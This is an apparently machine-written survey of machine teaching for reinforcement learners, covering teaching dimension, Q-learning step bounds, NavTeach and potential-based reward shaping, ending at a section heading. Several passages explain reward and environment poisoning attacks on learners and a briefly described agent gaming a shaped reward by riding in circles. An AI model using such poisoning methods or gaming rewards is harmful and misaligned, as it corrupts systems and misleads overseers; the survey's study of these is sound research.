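# Machine teaching for sequential decision learners: influencing a learner without controlling its algorithm

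## What does it mean to teach a learner whose algorithm you do not control?

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose what a learner experiences so that it ends up with particular knowledge or behavior. It is the inverse of machine learning, in which an algorithm turns given data into a model. The teacher, who chooses the data, already knows which model they want and looks for data from which the learner's algorithm will produce it. The learner updates by its own fixed rule, which the teacher cannot change.

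*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) describes two teachers who do not control the learner's algorithm. One is a geologist who can tell igneous from sedimentary rock but cannot put that knowledge directly into a student's head, so she chooses rock samples to show the student. The other is an attacker who sends a spam filter emails designed to shift its threshold until his spam gets through.

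Both of those learners sort things into categories. A learner that makes decisions over time, such as a robot or a recommendation system, is harder to teach because what it does next depends on what it has learned so far. But the main concepts come from the sorting problem, which is also easier to picture.

### Two examples are enough

Suppose a learner has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, where numbers below the cut-off are negative and the rest are positive. From random labelled examples, it needs about 1,000 to place the cut-off to within 0.001, because n random points lie roughly 1/n apart and the cut-off could be anywhere between the largest negative example and the smallest positive one. If the learner can choose which points to ask about, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about 10 questions. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs two examples, one just below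 it and one just above, whatever the precision. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) gives the version for a finite collection of points, where the teacher shows the nearest point on either side of the cut-off, whether the collection holds ten points or a million.

Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, arrived independently at a general theory of this; the journal versions followed in 1991 and 1995. Dasgupta and colleagues credit Anthony and others, in 1992, with a third independent discovery. Goldman and Kearns named the measure the teaching dimension. Let C be the class of yes-or-no rules that the learner might entertain. A teaching set for a rule c is a set of labelled examples that c fits and no other rule in C fits. Then

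TD(C) = max over rules c in C of ( min over teaching sets T for c of |T| ).

In words: find the smallest teaching set for each rule, and report the size for the rule that needs the most.

The definition requires the examples to work on every consistent learner, meaning every learner that never contradicts an example it has seen. Otherwise, teacher and learner could cheat by agreeing on a code in which item 17 stands for rule 17, and one example would always suffice. But this requirement can force the teacher to show many examples. Goldman and Kearns consider a class in which one rule answers yes to every item and each of the other rules answers yes to every item except one. To teach the all-yes rule, the teacher must show every item, which takes |C| − 1 examples, the most that any class can need. Without the all-yes rule, the teaching dimension of the class falls to one. Shinohara and Miyano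 proved that finding a smallest teaching set is NP-complete, though a greedy method gets within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

Many modern learners pick one model by minimising some error, rather than keeping a list of all the rules that fit. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) extends the measure to them. The details of the update rule matter a great deal for these learners. To teach an ordinary least-squares learner a line through the origin with slope 1, the teacher needs only the point (1, 1). A ridge regression learner adds a penalty that shrinks its estimates towards zero, so the teacher has to exaggerate. With a penalty weight of 1, the right point is (1, 2), but if the weight is really 2, that point produces a slope of 2/3. Zhu and colleagues use a case like this to show how a lesson that is perfect for one learner misteaches a slightly different one.

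### When the learner acts

So far, the learner has accepted whatever the teacher provides. *The Sample Complexity of Teaching-by-Reinforcement on Q-Learning* (Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, 2021) uses the word "puppet" for a learner whose every experience, including its own actions, is dictated by the teacher. Most learners that act are not puppets and receive lessons only in the states they choose to visit.

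Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, mention parents who want their child to come home after school, but the child may go to the park instead. In a version with invented numbers, the child chooses at the school gate between going to the park, which is worth 2 to the child, and walking home, which is worth 0. Going to the park uses up the afternoon. At home, the child can watch television, worth 1, or do homework, worth 0.

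This is a Markov decision process, or MDP: a set of states (the gate, home), the actions available, a reward for each action, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Here those probabilities are all zero or one. A policy gives an action for every state. Left alone, the child's best policy is the park at the gate and television at home. The parent's target policy is to walk home and then do homework. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward expected from taking it in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. With television to follow, walking home has a Q-value of 1, against 2 for the park. (Longer problems usually give later rewards less weight, which this one ignores.)

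Now suppose the parent offers a reward of 3 for homework. A child who knew about the offer and planned ahead would work out that walking home is now worth 3, and go. Zhang and Parkes assume an agent like this, which knows its rewards and solves the planning problem. A child who learns only from experience goes to the park as usual and never discovers the reward. The parent first has to get the child to walk home, perhaps by rewarding the walk as well, and then has to wait until the child tries the homework, or make television less attractive. Once the child has collected the 3 a few times, its estimate of walking home is also about 3, and the parent can stop rewarding the walk. Early mistakes can also prevent later learning. If the first afternoon at home goes badly, the child lowers its estimate of walking home and stays away, so the parent has no chance to teach it again.

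Regret measures how much reward a learner has lost compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. Before the parent interferes, the best fixed policy earns 2 an afternoon. If the child spends 10 of its first 100 afternoons in front of the television, it loses 1 each time and its regret is 10. If it keeps doing this one day in ten, its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, and its average loss never shrinks. If it instead experiments less and less, it might lose only 100 over 10,000 afternoons. If that pattern continues, its regret is sublinear, meaning that the total grows more slowly than T and the average per round goes to zero. A learner with this property is called a no-regret learner.

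### What the teacher can change

The parent in the example uses payments, which the teacher funds and the learner receives. Zhang and Parkes cap the expected total and rule out negative payments. A teacher who can change the rewards themselves has more options, because it can intercept the signal and replace it with a higher or lower number. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews so that a shopping platform's ranking system learns to promote his product. Some teachers also control transitions, which determine the state that follows an action. Rakhsha and Radanovic (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, study an attacker who can alter both rewards and transitions and wants to stay unnoticed.

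A teacher can instead demonstrate the task. The learner watches sequences of states and actions and either copies them or infers which rewards the demonstrator is pursuing. This removes most of the difficulty of getting the learner to the important states, because a good demonstration already passes through them. But the teacher has to be able to perform the task the way the learner would, and as Zhang, Bharti and colleagues observe, a dog trainer cannot always show the dog how to fetch a ball in its mouth.

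Finally, a teacher that plays in the same game as the learner can teach through its own moves, because they are part of what the learner experiences. To do this, the teacher may have to give up moves that would have served it better in the short run.

### Three ways to count the cost

Researchers measure teaching effort in steps, payments or the size of the reward changes, and a result for one measure does not carry over to another.

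Zhang, Bharti and colleagues measure teaching effort by the expected number of steps before the learner has the target policy, with no added penalty for large rewards. They define the teaching dimension of a reward learner as this number for the worst combination of MDP, starting Q-values and target policy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which deals with teaching a reward function across several MDPs, uses a related measure that counts both the environments and the items of data.

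A teacher can influence an agent by offering it payments from a fixed budget. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly, for inducing one specified policy when the teacher knows the agent's rewards. Zhang and Parkes show that the problem becomes NP-hard if the teacher instead wants the most valuable policy that the budget can induce.

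Rakhsha and colleagues charge for the size of the reward changes and add a penalty for disobedience. If r is the true reward and r′ the one that the learner sees, the cost is the average over all steps of

|r − r′| + λ · (1 if the step is off-target, 0 if not),

where an off-target step is one at which the learner does not take the action the teacher wants, and λ sets how much the teacher minds.

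The choice of currency changes which strategy looks good. Paying 3 for homework costs the parent 3 every afternoon. If the parent could instead make the park feel worse by 3 and television by 2, without changing the rewards for walking home or homework, the target policy would earn 0 and either alternative would earn −1. Each off-target afternoon would then add 1 to the child's regret, as measured in the altered rewards. A no-regret child can have only a sublinear number of these afternoons, and the parent interferes only on them, so the parent's average change to the rewards per afternoon falls towards zero. Rakhsha and colleagues build their attack on the same construction. The teacher can interfere so rarely because it uses only penalties, which leave the child with 0 an afternoon instead of 2. A teacher limited to payments cannot use this strategy.

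### How much the teacher knows

At one extreme is white-box teaching, in which the teacher knows the learner's update rule and can see its internal state. In the work of Zhang, Bharti and colleagues, the teacher reads the learner's current table of Q-values and knows the formula that updates it, so it can compute a reward that will give a chosen action the highest value. A teacher's model of the learner can become inaccurate over time. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) examines how this happens when a second teacher intervenes unobserved, or when the learner updates differently from what the teacher assumed.

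A teacher may instead know only a performance guarantee, which tells it that the learner will do well by some standard but not how the learner computes anything. The original teaching dimension works this way. Goldman and Kearns assume only that the learner is consistent with its examples and draws its rules from a class that the teacher knows. For learners that act, the usual guarantee is no regret, and the parent's arithmetic in the last example shows how much a teacher can gain from that alone.

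Finally, the teacher may know nothing about the learner's algorithm. Zhu and colleagues describe a teacher who supplies data, observes only how far the result falls short of the target, and searches by trial and error. It is difficult to prove much about this case because the learner might ignore its experience altogether, and no teacher could influence such a learner. Any guarantee of success has to rule out such learners, which already means assuming something about the learner's performance.

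The label "black-box" covers both of these situations, and much of the theory that uses it assumes a guarantee about the learner. Rakhsha and colleagues describe their attacker as having no prior knowledge of the environment or the learners. It does need very little, but the learners must be no-regret. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), the black box is the environment, whose parameters the attacker does not know. The learner belongs to a specific family that acts on optimistic estimates of what it has not yet explored. Dasgupta and colleagues teach a classifier whose class of rules is hidden, provided it agrees with every example it has seen. In *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023), the teacher has no access to the learner's model or policy and has to infer the policy from trajectories, but it knows that the learner infers rewards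 from demonstrations. These results are still useful, but a reader should check what a method assumes about the learner before concluding that it works on any learner.

### Why teaching and poisoning are the same problem

Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's task as one optimisation problem nested inside another:

minimise Risk(θ) + η · Cost(D), subject to θ = Learn(D).

D is the experience that the teacher arranges, and Learn is the learner's own algorithm, which turns D into a model or policy θ. Risk measures how far θ is from what the teacher wants, and η sets the weight on the teacher's cost. An attack on existing data changes only two things: D becomes the original data plus a change δ, and the cost depends on the size of δ. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) solved this nested problem to find the best attacks on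 several standard learners, including logistic and linear regression. In the sequential case, the cost formula of Rakhsha and colleagues plays the same role. It penalizes reward changes and off-target steps but has no term for whether the target policy is good for the learner, so an honest tutor and a saboteur could both use it unchanged.

Results about teaching therefore also apply to attacks, and vice versa. A fast teaching method can be used as an attack. A proof that teaching a certain policy takes at least a given amount of effort also shows that any attacker with the same means and knowledge needs at least that much effort to make the learner adopt it. *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family* (2013) already presented optimal teaching as a way to quantify the power and limits of such attackers.

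The equivalence holds for a learner that does not know about the teacher. If the learner does know, the teacher's purpose matters. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner that expects help can infer something from the choice of examples and so need fewer of them, while one that expects an attack can defend itself. Most of the theory assumes a learner that does neither and applies its update rule to whatever data it receives.

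## How many steps does teaching take when the teacher knows the update rule?

Zhang and colleagues work out how many steps a white-box teacher needs, in the worst case, to teach a Q-learning agent a target policy through rewards. The number ranges from one step per state to one that grows exponentially with the distance the agent has to travel, depending on how much of the agent's experience the teacher can control. A teacher with the same powers but less knowledge cannot do better, so these numbers are a benchmark for methods that assume less.

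### The learner and its table

A Q-learning agent keeps a Q-table, which holds its current estimate of the Q-value for each combination of state and action. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes one entry of the table:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · M′).

Here α is the learning rate, the weight the agent gives to its latest experience. M′ is the highest estimate in the next state, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate in its current state. With probability ε, it explores by picking one of the other actions at random.

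Zhang and colleagues assume that the teacher sees the Q-table at every step and can give rewards of any size. They also assume that, whatever action the agent has just taken, some reward will move that action to the top of the Q-table's ranking for its state, another will move it to the bottom, and another will leave the ranking unchanged. Ordinary Q-learning meets this assumption, as do UCB-H and UCB-B, two variants with proven guarantees on how fast they learn without a teacher.

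Teaching ends as soon as the agent ranks the target action first in every state. The teacher then stops the training, and the agent keeps that policy. Its estimates may be wildly wrong, but this does no harm if the agent never updates them again. An agent that kept learning from the environment's own rewards could drift away from the target, so the step counts include the steps needed to reach the policy but not any needed to maintain it.

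### One state in one step

A Level 1 teacher, the most powerful that Zhang and colleagues consider, dictates the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Take the child who is at home and prefers television, with an estimate of 1, to homework, with an estimate of 0. The teacher makes the child do homework and wants a reward that puts homework ahead by some small margin θ. Let M be the highest current estimate in the state. Setting the new estimate equal to M + θ and solving for the reward gives

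r = (M + θ − (1 − α) · Q(s, a)) / α − γ · M′.

In this case, M is 1, the current estimate for homework is 0, and M′ is 0 because the afternoon ends there. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a margin of 0.1, the reward has to be 1.1/0.1 = 11. The child's estimate for homework then rises from 0 to 1.1, just above television. A child with a learning rate of 0.5 needs a reward of only 2.2. If the teacher wrongly believed the rate was 0.5 and offered 2.2 to the child whose rate is 0.1, the estimate for homework would rise to just 0.22, still below television.

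Each update changes only one entry, so teaching the agent in one state cannot undo what it learned in another. The teacher can therefore send the agent from one untaught state to the next and spend one step in each. In the worst case, every state starts with a wrong action ranked highest, and the agent has to visit them all. The teaching dimension at Level 1 is thus exactly S, the number of states.

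### When the learner picks its own actions

A Level 2 teacher still chooses the states and rewards but cannot override the agent's action. Suppose there are A actions and the agent ranks the target action last. If the agent never explores, it will not try the target action until every other action ranks lower. The teacher punishes each action the agent takes, which sends that action to the bottom of the ranking, so the target action is on top after A − 1 visits.

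Random exploration has two opposite effects on this process. The agent might try the target action by luck, in which case the teacher gives a large reward and finishes the lesson at once. But it might also try an action that already ranks below the target, and then the visit achieves nothing. Zhang and colleagues write T(n) for the expected number of visits when n actions rank above the target. Weighting each possible outcome of a visit by its probability gives an equation that links T(n) to T(n − 1), with the solution

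T(n) = n / (1 − ε · (A − 1 − n)/(A − 1)).

In the worst case, n is A − 1 and the term with ε disappears, because the lucky visits and the wasted ones cancel exactly. Teaching then takes A − 1 visits however much the agent explores. When the target starts higher in the ranking, exploration slows teaching. With four actions and only one above the target, an agent that never explores needs one visit, and an agent that explores half the time needs 1.5 on average.

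A Level 2 teacher can keep the agent in each state until the lesson there is complete and then move it to the next state, so the teaching dimension is S(A − 1).

### When the learner has to travel

Few real teachers can put a learner in whatever state a lesson requires. At Level 3, after the agent acts, the teacher can choose any next state that has a nonzero probability in the environment, however small. At Level 4, the environment draws the next state at random, and the teacher controls only the rewards. Zhang and colleagues equate Level 4 with optimal reward shaping.

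Three more quantities now matter. The agent acts in episodes of H steps and returns to the start after each one. The diameter D is the number of moves on the shortest route to the hardest state to reach, and p_min is the smallest nonzero transition probability.

To show how many steps travel can take, Zhang and colleagues construct the peacock MDP. Its neck is a line of D states, and each episode starts at the first. A tail of S − D − 1 states fans out from the end of the neck. The remaining state is a trap that the agent can leave only when the episode ends. In each neck state, one action can take the agent forward and all the others lead to the trap. Every action in a tail state also leads to the trap, so the agent can visit the tail at most once per episode.

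Suppose the agent ranks the target action last in every tail state. Each tail state then needs A − 1 visits, for the same reason as at Level 2. To make one of these visits, the agent has to pick the forward action D times in a row. The proof gives the teacher every advantage: the agent already ranks the forward action first all along the neck, and the teacher always chooses the transition that moves it forward. Even so, the agent explores with probability ε in each neck state, and one stray action sends it to the trap. It gets through with probability (1 − ε)^D, so each visit takes (1/(1 − ε))^D episodes on average. An episode uses up H steps whether or not the agent gets through. The total is

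(S − D − 1) · (A − 1) · H · (1/(1 − ε))^D steps.

A peacock with 10 states has five neck states, four tail states and one trap. Suppose there are four actions, episodes last 10 steps, and the agent explores a tenth of the time. The agent already prefers the right actions in the neck, but because it explores, it gets through in only 59% of episodes, so reaching the tail takes about 17 steps on average. Each of the four tail states needs three visits, for a total of about 203 steps. No Level 3 teacher can do better in this example.

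### Teaching the route first

Normally the agent has not yet learned the way to the tail. Suppose it ranks some other action first in all five neck states, and the teacher gives informative rewards only in the tail. The agent then picks the forward action only by chance, with probability 1/30 in each neck state, so it reaches the tail about once in 24 million episodes.

Zhang and colleagues solve this with an algorithm called NavTeach, short for "navigation-then-teach". It first teaches the agent a route to a state and then teaches the target action there. To plan the lessons, it finds a shortest route from the start to every state. These routes form a tree in which no state is more than D moves from the start. NavTeach then works backwards through the tree, teaching each state only after all the states beyond it.

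NavTeach may have to teach the agent something that contradicts the target policy. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with four states, numbered 0 to 3, and two actions. The first action leads from state 0 to 2, from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 3, and then keeps the agent in state 3. The second action leads from state 0 straight to 1. The target policy is to take the first action everywhere, which gets the agent to state 3 in three moves. The shortcut gets it there in two, so NavTeach begins by teaching the agent to take the wrong action in state 0. By the time it has taught state 3, the agent already takes the right action in state 1, because the route passed through that state. NavTeach then teaches the first action in state 0, which takes the agent to state 2 and is also what the target policy requires.

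NavTeach orders the lessons so that this sort of change does no damage. Setting the target action in a state may block the route to the states beyond it, but by then the agent has finished its lessons in those states. When the agent strays from the route, NavTeach protects finished lessons by giving exactly the reward that leaves the estimate unchanged.

A tree that connects S states has S − 1 links. NavTeach teaches the action for each link only once, because successive routes share their early parts. It also has to teach S target actions, which makes at most 2S − 1 lessons. Each lesson takes at most A − 1 visits on average, and each visit takes at most (1/(1 − ε))^D episodes of H steps. The total for any environment is therefore at most

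(2S − 1) · (A − 1) · H · (1/(1 − ε))^D steps.

This has the same form as the peacock figure, apart from constants and the difference between S and S − D. Zhang and colleagues remove most of that difference by counting more carefully, because if one state is D moves away, some of the others must be closer to the start and take fewer steps to reach.

At Level 4, the environment can also make a planned move fail. The probability that a move succeeds may now be as low as (1 − ε) · p_min, so this product replaces 1 − ε in the formula. The proof of the lower bound also needs a slightly different construction. In the original peacock, a single action leads to all the tail states, so the probability of reaching any one of them shrinks as the tail grows. Zhang and colleagues replace this arrangement with a branching tree, in which one action leads to the upper branch and another to the lower.

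The table applies the four results to an environment with S = 10, A = 4, H = 10, D = 5, ε = 0.1 and p_min = 0.5.

| Level | What the teacher controls | Teaching dimension | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State, action, reward and next state | S | 10 |
| 2 | State, reward and next state | S(A − 1) | 30 |
| 3 | Reward, and the choice among possible next states | order SAH · (1/(1 − ε))^D | about 680 |
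| 4 | Reward only | order SAH · (1/((1 − ε) · p_min))^D | about 21,700 |

The first two figures are exact. The others omit constant factors, so they are rough indications of how many steps teaching takes, not predictions. With the constants included, the worst case at Level 3 is between the peacock's 203 steps and NavTeach's upper bound of about 965. At Level 4, the upper bound is about 30,900.

All four teachers know the same things about the learner, and most of the increase in steps comes from losing control over where the agent goes. Taking away the teacher's choice of action only triples the number of steps, from 10 to 30. Making the agent travel multiplies that number by more than 20, and leaving the transitions to chance multiplies it by another 32 (2 to the power of D).

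### Why random exploration makes a learner slow to teach

If the agent in the example explored half the time instead of a tenth, the Level 3 figure would rise from about 680 to 12,800. If it never explored, the figure would be 400. In a single state, exploration makes no difference to the worst case, as the calculation for Level 2 showed. It adds steps here because the agent has to choose correctly D times in a row to reach the state where it is taught, and exploring at any of those choices can lead it to choose wrongly.

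This reverses the usual advice about exploration. An unaided learner needs to try actions that look bad, because some of them may turn out to be good. A Q-learner that never explores may therefore settle on a poor policy. But it is the easiest learner to teach when the teacher is fully informed, since the teacher already knows which actions it should try and can make them look attractive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are hard to teach if they explore at random. The difficulty comes from the randomness rather than from exploration itself. UCB-H and UCB-B explore by giving little-tried actions optimistic estimates and then taking the action with the highest estimate, so a teacher who can see the table can predict what they will do.

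Removing the learner's randomness does not reduce the number of steps if the environment is just as unreliable, because the two have the same effect in the formula. In the example, a Level 4 agent that never explores still needs on the order of 12,800 steps when the environment spoils half of its moves, the same as a Level 3 agent that explores half the time.

The peacock is also an unusually harsh environment, because one wrong action wastes the rest of the episode. In a building with several corridors, a robot that takes a wrong turn may lose only a few steps. The exponential number of steps is a worst case, and teaching can take far fewer when the environment lets the agent recover from mistakes.

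A taught learner and an unaided one have different goals, which complicates any comparison of their step counts. On its own, UCB-B can get within δ of the best achievable total reward in on the order of H³SA/δ² steps. Zhang and colleagues point out that a teacher needs only about HSA steps if every state is reasonably easy to reach, which is better by a factor of H². But the unaided learner can ignore states that it almost never reaches, because they hardly affect its total reward, and so D does not appear in its bound. The taught learner has to get the action right in every state, so in an environment with a long neck, most of the teacher's effort could go into states that barely affect the reward. Teaching dimension is defined by learning the target policy exactly, so a teacher who cares only about good performance might finish much sooner than these bounds suggest.

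### Finding the shortest lesson is hard

The shortest lesson for one particular learner in one particular environment could be much shorter than the teaching dimension. Zhang and colleagues give efficient algorithms for finding this lesson at Levels 1 and 2. They prove that finding it at Level 3 is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm exists for all cases unless P = NP.

The proof turns the asymmetric travelling salesman problem into a teaching problem. The original problem is to find the shortest trip along one-way streets that starts at a given point and visits every junction at least once. In the teaching problem, each junction becomes a state with two actions, both of which lead to the same set of neighbouring junctions. The learner initially prefers the first action in every state, and the target policy is to take the second action in every state.

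One visit is enough to teach each state. The teacher punishes the learner for taking the first action and rewards it for taking the second, so either way the learner ends up preferring the second. The learner's choice doesn't affect where it can go next, so a Level 3 teacher can send it down any street that leaves the junction. The teacher therefore only has to optimise the order of the visits, and the shortest lesson is the shortest trip through every junction. An efficient method that always found the shortest lesson would also solve the travelling salesman problem efficiently.

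The construction needs an episode long enough for the whole trip. Zhang and colleagues set the episode length to D², which is too short for a map with many dead-end junctions close to the start. Setting it to S² fixes the argument, because the shortest trip never takes more than S² steps.

Teaching is practical despite this result, because NavTeach needs only a map and an ordering of the states, and a computer can find both quickly. However, the teacher cannot be sure that the lesson is the shortest possible for a given case.

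### Capped rewards and other learners

Zhang and colleagues extend their results to SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but chooses its next action before it updates its estimate for the last one. If a SARSA agent visits the same state twice in a row, it chooses its second action before it has learned from the first, so the second visit may be wasted. This can double the number of visits a state needs, to 2A − 2. Teachers at Levels 1 and 2 can avoid the problem by alternating between states, which adds one step overall. At Levels 3 and 4, the total number of steps at most doubles.

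They leave open what happens when the teacher can give only rewards of limited size, and whether similar results hold for policy-gradient learners, which do not rank actions in a table. Later work has made progress on both, but none of the results below establishes a teaching dimension.

A cap on rewards can slow a lesson or make it impossible, as the example of the child at home shows. With a learning rate of 0.1, the teacher needed a reward of 11 to put homework ahead of television in one step. If the largest possible reward is 3, even a teacher who can force the child to do homework needs four afternoons. Now suppose that all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and that the child chooses its own actions and never explores. If the teacher gives television a reward of 0 every afternoon, its estimate falls to 0.9, then 0.81, and so on, but never reaches homework's estimate of zero, so the child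 never switches.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) proves that a learner much simpler than Q-learning can be taught quickly even with capped rewards. In each round, the teacher observes the learner's current policy and issues a complete new set of rewards. The learner then switches, in every state, to the action with the highest immediate reward. If the target policy is optimal, the learner reaches an optimal policy in a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions. The cap does little harm because this learner, unlike Q-learning, has no old estimates to overcome, and even a tiny difference in reward changes its action. It also updates all of its states at once, so the teacher doesn't have to lead it to particular states, as it does with Q-learning.

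*When Can You Poison Rewards?* covers learners with memory and environments the learner must travel through, and it also limits the size of the altered rewards. It provides a test for whether a teacher can get any no-regret learner to follow a target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The test does not give the number of steps a particular learner would need.

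A policy-gradient learner stores a probability for each action, or the numbers that determine it, and gradually shifts these probabilities towards actions that earn more than average. No single reward can make the least likely action the most likely, so the one-step lesson that the Q-learning results rely on has no direct equivalent.

The closest thing to a count of steps comes from language model training, where the teacher is a reward model, a second program that scores the learner's outputs. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on the time a policy-gradient learner needs to raise its expected reward by a given amount. When all rewards lie between −1 and 1, that time is at least on the order of V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards across the outputs the learner initially tends to produce. If V falls by a factor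 of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. A reward model that gives nearly the same score to everything the learner is likely to write therefore teaches slowly, even if it ranks every pair of outputs correctly.

Experiments by Razin and colleagues support this. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models as teachers, and measured its progress with a separate, higher-quality reward model that stood in for human judgment. One teacher ranked all outputs perfectly but gave them similar scores, and the learner improved more slowly with it than with less accurate teachers that separated the outputs more. After one pass through the training data, the learner's improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with the teacher's accuracy on the learner's own outputs. The advantage of an inaccurate teacher may not last, because the learner can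 eventually exploit the teacher's mistakes.

Razin and colleagues also prove an upper bound for a simplified learner that stores a separate number for each possible output. Well-chosen rewards achieve the desired improvement in a time on the order of 1/p, where p is the initial probability of some output that is good enough. If a good output requires D correct choices in a row, and the learner makes each of them with probability q, then p is q^D and the time is on the order of (1/q)^D, which is exponential in D. With q = 1 − ε, this is the same factor as in the peacock's neck. NavTeach keeps q high by rewarding the agent for each correct move along the route, which a reward model that scores only finished outputs cannot do.

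The best rewards for a policy-gradient learner may also be deliberately wrong. Suppose the learner often produces a mediocre output and seldom produces the best one. If both score above average, the learner reinforces the mediocre output faster because that output appears more often, and the probability of the best output can fall at first. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a teacher that gives the mediocre output the same low score as the bad ones. The probability of the best output then rises from the start, and the learner nears the best possible reward in time on the order of 1 divided by the best output's initial probability. The Level 2 teacher does something similar when it pushes down every action that ranks above the target.

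These bounds for policy-gradient learners are still far from comparable to the results for Q-learning. They measure time in an idealised process in which the learner knows the exact direction of improvement and moves along it continuously, whereas Zhang and colleagues count steps in the environment. The bounds also concern the reward for a complete output, so they do not cover a learner that has to reach many states and learn the right action in each. Devidze tests a policy-gradient learner on tasks that require moving between states, including a grid of four rooms with a single reward at the goal. The learner improved considerably faster when the teacher adapted the rewards to its current policy than when the rewards were fixed, but this evidence comes from small simulations and has no corresponding bound on the number of steps.

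## When does changing the rewards speed up learning without changing what is learned?

The white-box teacher in the last section stopped the training as soon as the learner ranked the right actions first. If the learner keeps learning, the teacher has to be more careful, because any reward it adds becomes part of what the learner tries to maximise. Adding rewards to speed up or direct learning is called reward shaping. Typically the task gives a reward only at the end, and the teacher adds smaller rewards along the way as hints. The aim here is to speed up the learner's search for the policy that is best under the original rewards.

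One form of reward bonus never changes which policies are best, and a teacher can use it without knowing the learner's algorithm. The time it saves depends on the learner.

### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a Sarsa agent to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

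Klassen gives a small example of the problem. Four positions lie in a row, with the goal after the last one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives -1. If the teacher adds 3 for each step forward along the row, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives -1, so the learner gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting and no time limit, it gets the most reward by repeating this forever and never reaching the goal.

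The repair is to charge 3 for each step back. A round trip then costs 2, exactly as it did before the teacher interfered.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The teacher assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. When the learner moves from s to s′, the teacher adds

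F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's discount factor. This is potential-based shaping.

If two states have potentials 0 and 5 and γ is 0.9, moving from the first to the second adds 0.9 · 5 − 0 = 4.5 to the reward, and moving back adds 0.9 · 0 − 5 = −5. The learner discounts the move back because it comes one step later, so the round trip adds 4.5 − 0.9 · 5 = 0.

A round trip that starts from the higher state adds up to −5 + 0.9 · 4.5 = −0.95. A learner that stays in the higher state for two steps loses 0.5 at each step, which with discounting is also 0.5 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.95, so the learner isn't penalized for moving. The total doesn't depend on the route the learner takes between the start and the end.

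The proof for longer routes uses the same cancellation. Over T steps, the bonuses add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potentials in the middle cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded, and the task never ends, then the first term on the right shrinks to zero. Every policy's expected total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best policies stay the best. The argument works from any starting state, so a nearly optimal policy also stays within the same margin of optimal. It doesn't use the transition probabilities, the original rewards or the learner's update rule.

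If an episode ends after 10 steps, finishing in the state with potential 5 is worth 0.9¹⁰ · 5, or about 1.74, more than finishing in the state with potential 0. This difference could draw the learner to the wrong state. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes it.

The guarantee covers the policies that are best under the rewards, but a particular learner may never find them. For example, a learner that stops exploring too early may settle on one poor policy with the bonus and a different poor policy without it.

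### Other bonuses are safe only in some tasks

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other additive bonus can make the learner prefer a suboptimal policy in some MDP. To see why, suppose a bonus adds up to 1 more along one endless route than along another from the same state. If the second route is better by 0.5 under the original rewards, the bonus reverses the learner's choice. A teacher who doesn't know the original rewards can't rule this out, so a safe bonus has to add up to the same amount along every route from a given state. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave prove in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) that every bounded bonus with this property is potential-based.

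The online chapter *Reward Shaping* traces the basic result to work by Porteus in 1975. It also notes that Ng and colleagues relied on a strong assumption about the possible transitions to prove the converse, that only potential-based bonuses are safe. Jenner and colleagues weaken this assumption by letting the teacher know that some moves are impossible, such as walking through a wall. Potential-based bonuses are still the only safe ones, provided that whenever two different states could come next, different actions could lead to them. Without that condition, the learner might be unable to choose between two routes, and a larger bonus for one of them might do no harm.

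A teacher who knows the task in more detail can change the rewards in more ways without changing what is learned. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In the earlier example of the child at the school gate, the park was worth 2 and going home to watch television was worth 1. Adding 0.5 to television is not potential-based, because homework also ends the afternoon but gets no bonus. It is still harmless, because the park remains worth more. Adding 1.5 would send the child home. The teacher has to know the child's rewards to tell which of these bonuses is safe, whereas a potential-based bonus is safe without that knowledge.

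### The bonus acts like a different starting estimate

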